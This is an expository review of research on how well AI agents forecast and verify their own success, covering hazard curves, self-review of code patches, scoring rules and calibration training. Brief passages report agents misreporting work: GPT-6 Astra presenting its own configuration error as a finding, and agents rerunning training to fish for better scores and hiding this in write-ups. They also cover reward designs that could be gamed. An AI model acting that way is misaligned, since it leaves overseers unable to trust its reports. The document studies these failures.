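The choice of curve makes a large difference to forecasts of very reliable work. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, the constant-hazard rule predicts 99% success only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, the limit is about 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the k = 0.6 curve and predicts 99% success on tasks 20 times as long. Ord concludes that estimates at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

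The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if an agent's risk of failure doesn't fall as it gets further into any one of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this curve, as Ord had already noted in a footnote. In the earlier example, the risk is constant within each task, but 32% of attempts fail in the first 50 steps and only 17% of the remaining ones fail in the next 50, because most of the attempts that survive are at easy tasks.

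Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither of the two standard curves, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within every task. Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If every task had a 57% chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed 32% of the time. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both would succeed 51% of the time, because runs of the easy tasks always succeed. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that hazards fall within tasks, and for some of the strongest models the runs suggested a rise.

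That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was also the first half of a 48-step task. The open model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96 steps.

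Such arithmetic is very different from repairing software, but if the same thing happens there, the engineer can't forecast success on a ten-hour repair by raising the agent's success rate on one-hour repairs to the tenth power. The first hour's work may also be harder for the agent when it is part of a longer job.

### When errors lead to more errors

If steps are independent, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly extends what an agent can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that a model with accuracy p at every step completes tasks of length H with probability s, where

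H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and that rises to 693 steps at 99.9%.

They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. The models received a dictionary that gave a number for each word. In each turn they saw one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

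To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate after 100 correct turns, but they too got worse when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another.

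Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that don't reason first, removing the earlier turns from the record helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the forecast for a task that a single error ruins, because the task has already failed by the time one error leads to another. It can even make a forecast based on average accuracy per step too low, because the errors cluster in a few attempts, leaving more attempts error-free.

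Self-conditioning matters more when the agent can undo a mistake, as it can in most software repairs. An agent prone to it becomes less likely to recover with each mistake it leaves in its record, so its forecast of success should fall as uncorrected mistakes build up. On SWE-bench, however, the Sonnet models' forecasts kept rising even on tasks they later failed.

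## Checking one's own finished work

Once the coding agent has finished its patch, it no longer has to guess how the remaining steps will go. Whether the patch repairs the login service is already settled, and the agent can read every line of it. If self-verification (the agent's judgement of its own completed work) were reliable, the engineer could accept the patches the agent approved and read only the rest.

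### Why checking should be easier

A computer may need weeks to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Code review has some of the same advantage. A programmer writing a patch has to find an edit that works among thousands that don't, while a reviewer has only one edit to judge. The reviewer can also reject it after finding a single fault, without knowing how to fix it.

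Approving a patch is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every fault. Most software has no equivalent of the multiplication, so the reviewer may need the same skills as the author. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 had faked. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its shapes, which an AI judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software.

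The advantage can also disappear when author and reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 40 work. A reviewer approves 36 of those and catches 80% of the 60 faulty ones, so it lets 12 faulty patches through. Of the 48 patches it approves, 75% work. Now suppose that 40 of the faulty patches come from a misreading of the code that the reviewer shares. It approves all 40 and catches 80% of the other 20, so it lets 44 faulty patches through. Of the 80 patches it now approves, 45% work, compared with 40% without any review.

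A second review with the same error rates, and otherwise independent of the first, would raise the 75% to about 93%. It would leave the 45% almost unchanged, because the second reviewer would misread the code too.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what looks like a real case. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Rereading the results wouldn't have helped unless Astra had also questioned its own settings.

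### Self-critique in 2023 and 2024

In early experiments, researchers asked language models to review and improve their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models couldn't improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse.

Reviewing its answers can make a model's work worse if the review doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then changes 10% of its answers, chosen roughly at random. It spoils eight right answers and changes two wrong ones. Even if it corrects both of those, its score drops to 74.

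Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that performance on planning tasks collapsed when models criticised their own plans. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) traced the weakness to an inability to find mistakes. Its models could correct a mistake if someone told them where it was.

Outside feedback can provide that information. Huang and colleagues cite work in which models repaired their code much better after seeing the results of running it, and other work that found similar gains from search engines and calculators. Because a review takes extra computation, they also call for a fairer comparison, against a model that uses that computation to answer the question several more times and chooses the most common answer.

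These results are dated, since they come from models that predate today's reasoning models. But they gave reason to doubt that checking work is easier for a language model than doing it, and newer experiments have tested this on much harder tasks.

### A hundred patches and their reviewers

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three.

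Other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after it. One copy reviewed the finished patch in the ordinary way, and another had instructions to look for bugs first. None of the forecasters could run code or tests, since that might have revealed the result. The table gives their average forecasts and the AUROC (the measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance) for the forecasts made before and after the work.

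| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Fault-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC:** before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
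| Ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Fault-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All but one of the average forecasts are too high. More surprisingly, for all three models, the ordinary review ranked the patches slightly less accurately than the forecast made before any patch existed. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The experiment gives no sign that reading the patch improves judgement, though it doesn't show that reading it makes judgement worse.

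Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it identified was having to know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, without being able to look it up.

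The reviewer gave the finished patch an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. The reviewer had noted that the patch added the new value and handled different software versions, and had called the logic sound. It had no better way to look up the name than the author did, but it now saw a specific name in code that otherwise looked right.

The agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment mostly stayed as confident as they worked or became more so. Here, confidence fell in the forecasts made during the work, and it fell almost equally for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 percentage points on the tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed, so the size of the fall was a slightly misleading sign of whether it would fail.

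Claude's average forecast of success was 17% three-quarters of the way through the work and 61% for the finished patch. The copy that judged work in progress had seen all the steps so far, including any false starts, while the reviewer saw the task and the completed patch. Neither was good at telling success from failure, so the jump probably reflects how finished work looks more than its quality.

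Kaddour and colleagues also write that reviews were less well calibrated than forecasts made in advance. The calibration errors they report support this only for GPT (0.42 for the review and 0.35 for the advance forecast). Claude's two errors were almost equal. Gemini's review had the lower error, because its advance forecasts averaged 99%, which made their error almost as large as it could be.

### Asking for faults instead of approval

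The instruction to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast by 12 to 15 percentage points. It can help in particular cases, such as a patch for the online library catalogue Open Library that was meant to make an identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed.

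To find out whether this was typical, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell for good and bad patches:

| Drop in average forecast | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the instruction only made the reviewer more pessimistic about everything. Someone with a record of past results could get the same benefit by adjusting the ordinary review's forecasts. When the researchers did this, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding review. As in the earlier example, a constant forecast would do just as well. For Gemini and Claude, the reviewer seems to have found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

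Suppose the engineer accepts any patch with a forecast of at least 70%. Across the three models, she would accept 72% of the bad patches after an ordinary review and still accept 45% after a fault-finding one. The fault-finding review costs about 52 cents per patch instead of 23, which is cheap if a bad patch locks users out of their accounts.

For all three models, even the fault-finding reviews were less accurate overall than a constant forecast. Claude's reviews had a Brier score of 0.26, against about 0.20 for forecasting 27% every time.

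Combining forecasts didn't solve the problem either. Taking the lower of the advance forecast and the ordinary review improved calibration for GPT and Claude, but it didn't improve the ranking. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best ranking (an AUROC of 0.68) but its worst calibration.

All of these reviewers could only read. An agent that can run the tests has evidence that doesn't depend on its own opinion of the code, and the early experiments suggest that this is the kind of feedback that helps. The results are a fair guide to what a second reading adds, but they probably understate the value of a review that includes good tests.

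### Lenient verdicts on one's own work

The reviewers might have been too generous because they were judging their own model's patches. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's work. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

So both reviewers preferred GPT's patches. These succeeded more often on the full set of tasks (35% against 22%), which may explain part of the preference. But both reviewers were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, and using a reviewer from another company wouldn't be enough to fix it.

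The models also make some of the same mistakes. Before the work, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An engineer who trusted their agreement would usually have been wrong. When told to look for faults, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

In other settings, models do show a preference for machine-written work. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by humans or by language models. The models consistently tended to choose the option a language model had described. They might simply have liked the style, or the descriptions might have been better.

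Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to human work that was better. Quality might explain the result with GPT's patches, but it can't explain this preference. The preference matters whenever an agent has to choose between its own work and someone else's. If a colleague has also written a repair for the login service, the engineer shouldn't ask the agent which of the two to use.

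An agent that reviews its own work too leniently along the way can spoil a whole project. A team including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers, six days for each, and software that simulated peer review. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from Nature Portfolio, the system ran hundreds of experiments and even caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed itself too leniently, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 and 1 out of 6.

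An agent can also report favourably on its work after its own check has found the flaw. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe two agents that had to invent a better way to train models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. Better self-checking wouldn't have helped the people reading these reports, because the agents had judged their work correctly and then reported it misleadingly.

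### Training a model to grade itself

A model trained to reason doesn't automatically learn to check reasoning. Training in mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer, which a faulty argument can also reach. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. At first, when asked to write a proof and grade it in the same response, the paper's own proof-writing model tended to call the proof correct even if a separate model easily found errors.

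They set out to remove the weakness through training, starting with the separate model, the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and score it, and earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

This still allowed the verifier to give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.

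The proof-writing model then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both were in the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s = 0. A model that claims a perfect score gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it properly gets 0.24. A correct proof with an honest assessment gets the full 1. Bluffing never pays under this rule, as long as the verifier is right, and the best strategy is to find and repair as many faults as possible before answering.

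The trained model could use its own assessments to produce better proofs. It revised its proofs of difficult competition problems up to seven times, and their quality rose with the number of revisions allowed. When it wrote 32 proofs of a problem, the one it rated highest was usually well above average. The researchers judged the proofs with their own verifier, which is a weakness because the proof-writing model had started as a copy of a verifier and might have the same blind spots.

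In the hardest tests, which human experts graded, a single model wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

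So a single model can both do the work and check it well, given the right training, and the failures of 2023 and 2024 don't reflect a fundamental limit. Repeated checks also help catch faults that the model detects only occasionally, but not faults it can't detect at all. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a fault, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time.

Training can also preserve such a blind spot. In the last two rounds, the researchers replaced human graders with an automatic procedure that gave a proof full marks if repeated checks found no genuine fault in it. A sample of these grades agreed well with expert judgement. But if every check missed a fault, training would have fully rewarded the model for making it again.

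### Proofs that a separate program checks

Some of the most striking AI results of 2026 were checked without relying on any language model's judgement. The AI wrote its proof in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, and a fixed program checked every step. The outcome of that check doesn't depend on how well the argument is written or on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. Nobody had to trust Claude's judgement about what was safe to remove, because Lean can check the shorter proof from scratch. Making a comparable cut to a login service's code without a similar check would be reckless.

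The author and the checker don't share the kind of blind spots that spoiled the earlier reviews. If Claude misunderstands a theorem and uses it wrongly, the checker rejects the step. The checker could still contain a bug, as the tools around the verified systems described earlier did. But for a wrong proof to pass, the bug would have to coincide with a mistake in the proof, and the two wouldn't come from the same misunderstanding.

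An accepted proof establishes that the stated theorem holds, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses the problem they had in mind. This is again the gap between specification and wish. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of another famous problem, from the mathematics of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. With a proof in Lean, experts can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the argument.

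Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show whether the AI will succeed next time. Suppose one agent submits 1,000 proofs and Lean accepts one, while another submits a single proof and Lean accepts it. The two theorems are equally certain, though the first agent fails 99.9% of the time. Published proofs are a poor guide to this rate because they leave out the failed attempts. A full record would be more reliable, but the next problem may be harder than those in the record, in which case predicting success from the record is ordinary forecasting.

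The agent's confidence in its own reasoning doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof either. It may be sure of a proof that Lean rejects, or doubtful about one that Lean accepts. A strict checker exposes false claims of success, which protects whoever uses the results but doesn't make the agent succeed more often. If the engineer accepted only patches with a machine-checked proof that the service rejects expired tokens, she could rely on every accepted patch to keep that property, but she still wouldn't know whether the agent would produce such a patch by Friday.

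## Training an agent to forecast its own failures

After the coding agent has attempted a few hundred repairs, its developer can train it on the results. Letting models learn from failures within one conversation, or telling them to look for faults, mostly made them more cautious without clearly improving how they ranked tasks by likelihood of success. Training changes the model itself, so it could in principle improve both calibration and ranking.

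### A reward that favours honest forecasts

Suppose the agent states its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1, and then attempts the task. Let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent receives the reward 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score for that task. Training makes highly rewarded forecasts more common.

Let p be the true chance of success, given what the agent knows. A success earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a failure earns 1 − c², so the average reward is

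p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and negative otherwise. So the average reward is highest when the agent states its true chance of success.

If that chance is 40%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.76 on average. A forecast of 80% scores 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.60 on average. A forecast of 0% also averages 0.60, because it is equally far from 40%.

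Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. For example, if the reward were 1 − |c − Y|, an agent with a 40% chance of success would receive 0.52 on average for honestly forecasting 40%, but 0.60 for forecasting 0%. It would therefore learn to forecast 0% for any task with less than an even chance of success.

The Brier reward is also higher when forecasts distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, a forecast of 50% for everything is calibrated and scores 0.75 on average, but separate forecasts of 90% and 10% score 0.91.

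All of this depends on Y being correct. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulated shopping environment mislabelled 4.4% to 14.0% of an agent's attempts, mostly by counting failures as successes. An agent trained on such labels would learn to forecast the simulator's labels instead of the agent's actual success.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

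Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

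R = Y − (c − Y)²

Using the penalty alone would be dangerous because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. With Y included, an honest answer scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.36 for the 60% answer and 0 for the deliberate mistake. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating that probability.

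This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average. The deliberate mistake would still earn 0, so the model would do better by making it.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six unfamiliar datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

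| Method | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar datasets | AUROC, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate model that judges the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the familiar questions correctly, against 63.0% with ordinary training, so training for calibration reduced accuracy only slightly. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was the best of these methods, but its calibration error was seven times as high as on familiar questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in the conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

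### From one answer to a whole episode

A model trained with RLCR states its confidence after it answers, which is a form of self-verification. An agent in the middle of a repair needs to forecast how the whole attempt will end. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trained an agent to make this forecast. The agent states its confidence at every step, and after the episode ends, the Brier reward scores each forecast against the final outcome.

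Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on recorded episodes from each of three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text games) and WebShop (simulated shopping). After training, the model's confidence scores ranked steps from successful episodes above steps from failed ones far more reliably. But a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did even better in two of the three environments.

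| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, with the influence of those two removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Step number helps predict success because successful attempts end early. In a later test on ALFWorld, 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but they accounted for only about 6% of all steps, so failed attempts must have been about four times as long. An agent that is still working at step 40 will probably fail, and an engineer can predict that from the step count alone. The last row suggests that training also taught the agent something beyond the step count. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they depend on about 20 successful steps.

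Run length can also distort a comparison because researchers often test forecasts a quarter of the way through a run, a point nobody can identify until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published predictor, which scored 0.63 at that point but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, when it had about as much of the run to read.

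Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, six per task, with four variants of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent succeeded about as often as before. Much of the drop in calibration error came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and forecasting 6% at every step would have given almost no calibration error.

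The ranking of early steps is better evidence of foresight, because step number doesn't help with that ranking. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that was rewarded for success and for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate forecasts, reached only 0.71.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can rank its successes above its failures without knowing how the current attempt is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two repairs to Django, a Python web framework. The same agent attempted each repair ten times, completing one nine times and the other once. A forecaster that gave every attempt at the easier repair a 90% chance and every attempt at the harder one 10% would rank nine of the ten successes above nine of the ten failures.

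The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, a success at the easier repair has a higher forecast than a failure at the harder one. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same repair, so their forecasts tie and each pair counts as half. In the remaining pair, a success at the harder repair has a lower forecast than a failure at the easier one. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either repair it is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same forecast.

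Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks make this effect much stronger. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs involved different tasks or different models. In one collection, a score based only on how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945. Hathidara's recorded episodes can't be used to separate the two abilities, since they include only one attempt per task.

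In the live attempts, training mostly improved the agent's ability to recognise hard tasks. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. With random sampling switched off, the untrained agent had forecast exactly 50% at that step for every task in a small test. But when Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable gain. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

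A separate agent trained in TextWorld got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over whole episodes. The control experiment couldn't establish that the confidence reward had caused the early gain.

Other kinds of forecaster have the same weakness. *EarlyEval (2026)* describes a predictor trained on the partial runs of earlier agents. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on coding tasks, its AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. When they compared only runs of the same task, its AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance. Predictors that use a model's internal activations did no better early in a run.

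Later steps are more informative, at least for weaker models. In one set of runs, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In another set, which covered 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that failures may become harder to spot as agents improve.

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its use. In simulations that replayed recorded runs, stopping bad attempts after five turns saved enough computation to be worthwhile only if the predictor had a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were hard was much more useful. With the same budget, an agent that favoured tasks it was likely to solve with little computation completed 162 of them, against 53 when it took tasks in turn. That simulation assumed that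 the average computation each task required was known in advance.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports much better results for telling attempts apart, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Its predictor reads the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and compares them with earlier attempts at the same task with known outcomes. The best scores came from complete runs and about 33 labelled attempts per task. With a strict confidence threshold, the predictor stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions were correct for 84% and 90% of those runs, respectively. On a third benchmark, which covers medical diagnosis, it did little better than chance.

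This doesn't contradict the results from coding, because the earlier attempts give the predictor something specific to compare with. This approach suits a developer who runs the same task many times during training, but an engineer with a single fault in her login service has no such collection of attempts.

### Correcting forecasts from outside

The easiest alternative to retraining the agent is to use its past results to adjust its forecasts. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same number, chosen to make the forecasts fit those results. Dividing by 3 turns 95% into 73% and 80% into 61%. The ranking of the forecasts stays the same.

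In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested this on agents that answered graduate-level science questions. They calculated each agent's confidence from the probabilities it had assigned to the words in its last step. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14 but left AUROC unchanged at 0.61.

They also trained a small separate predictor on 48 measurements of the whole run, such as how the agent's confidence in its words changed from step to step. Its calibration error was 0.10 and its AUROC was 0.71. Because it combines several signals, it can change the order of the forecasts. It is simple enough to train on a few hundred runs, but it works only on finished runs.

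Another option is to run the agent several times and use the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning (2026)*, this method ranked answers to factual questions well, with an AUROC of 0.74, but its calibration error was 0.32. Agreement is a poor measure of probability because a model can make the same mistake every time. It is also hard to measure in software, where two working patches may look different. If the engineer has tests that identify successful attempts, she can measure the success rate directly, but by then she probably has a working patch and no longer needs the forecast.

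### When the mix of tasks changes

Any method that learns from past results can fail when the tasks change. Suppose an agent has attempted 100 repairs that looked routine. It completed 76 of the 80 easy ones (95%) and 4 of the 20 hard ones (20%), for a total of 80. It can't tell the easy repairs from the hard ones in advance, so it forecasts an 80% chance of success for each and is perfectly calibrated.

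The company then fixes the causes of most easy faults. Of the next 100 repairs that look routine, 20 are easy and 80 are hard. The agent completes 19 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, or 35 in total. It still forecasts an 80% chance of success, so it is now overconfident by 45 percentage points, although its success rate on each kind of repair hasn't changed.

An agent that could tell easy repairs from hard ones would have forecast 95% for the easy ones and 20% for the hard ones, and would have stayed calibrated with either mix. Good ranking therefore gives some protection against a change of mix, but none if the new repairs include a kind the agent has never attempted or if easy repairs become harder.

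*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to forecast their success on mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. One version of the larger model, which gave its forecast before it started reasoning, had a calibration error of only 0.02 on mathematics. But its AUROC was 0.51, so it gave nearly the same forecast for every problem. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell from 83% to 5% and its calibration error rose to 0.76.

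This kind of training often seems to produce forecasts that hardly vary. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models (2026)* cites earlier findings that stated confidence often clusters around a few values even after training that rewards calibration. A low calibration error on familiar tasks can hide this clustering.

The engineer can detect a change in the mix of repairs by continuing to record results. If the agent completes 7 of the first 20 new repairs, its true success rate is probably between 15% and 59%. That is enough to reject the 80% forecast, but the range is too wide to give a precise new one.

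### Does calibration carry over?

Finlay and colleagues train a model to forecast whether it will answer a problem correctly, once before it reasons and again after it answers. Training compares the first forecast with the share of correct answers over many attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. When the researchers swapped these targets, calibration error was higher for both models they tested on every unfamiliar dataset.

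With the right targets, the larger model's final forecasts had a calibration error of 0.02 on mathematics, 0.03 on graduate-level science and 0.11 on trivia, but 0.40 on SimpleQA. Before reasoning, its forecasts on SimpleQA averaged about 88%, only slightly below those for mathematics. Reasoning reduced the average to about 45%, still nine times the model's actual success rate. The smaller model's first forecasts on SimpleQA averaged about 37%, so they at least partly reflected the questions' greater difficulty.

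Training therefore carried over well to some new subjects but badly to the one where the model almost always failed. This is unfortunate because a warning is most valuable when the agent is likely to fail.

These tests all used single questions. Hathidara trained the agent afresh in each environment, so those experiments don't show whether forecasting learned in one works in another. Some evidence about agents comes from separate predictors. Zhang and colleagues trained one on several datasets. On GAIA, an unfamiliar benchmark that involves planning and using tools, it was the best calibrated of the methods they compared. But the predictor Gill and colleagues trained didn't carry over to new benchmarks. Even with labelled attempts at the new tasks, it did no better than an untrained version, and sometimes did worse.

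A track record can be a poor guide even within one subject, as Ren and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4o-mini on predictions from tables of data. Differences between datasets accounted for 19% of the variation in its scores. That share rose to 53% when the researchers adjusted for difficulty by dividing each score by that of a conventional model trained on the same data. The model did have stronger and weaker subjects, but differences in difficulty between individual questions largely hid them.

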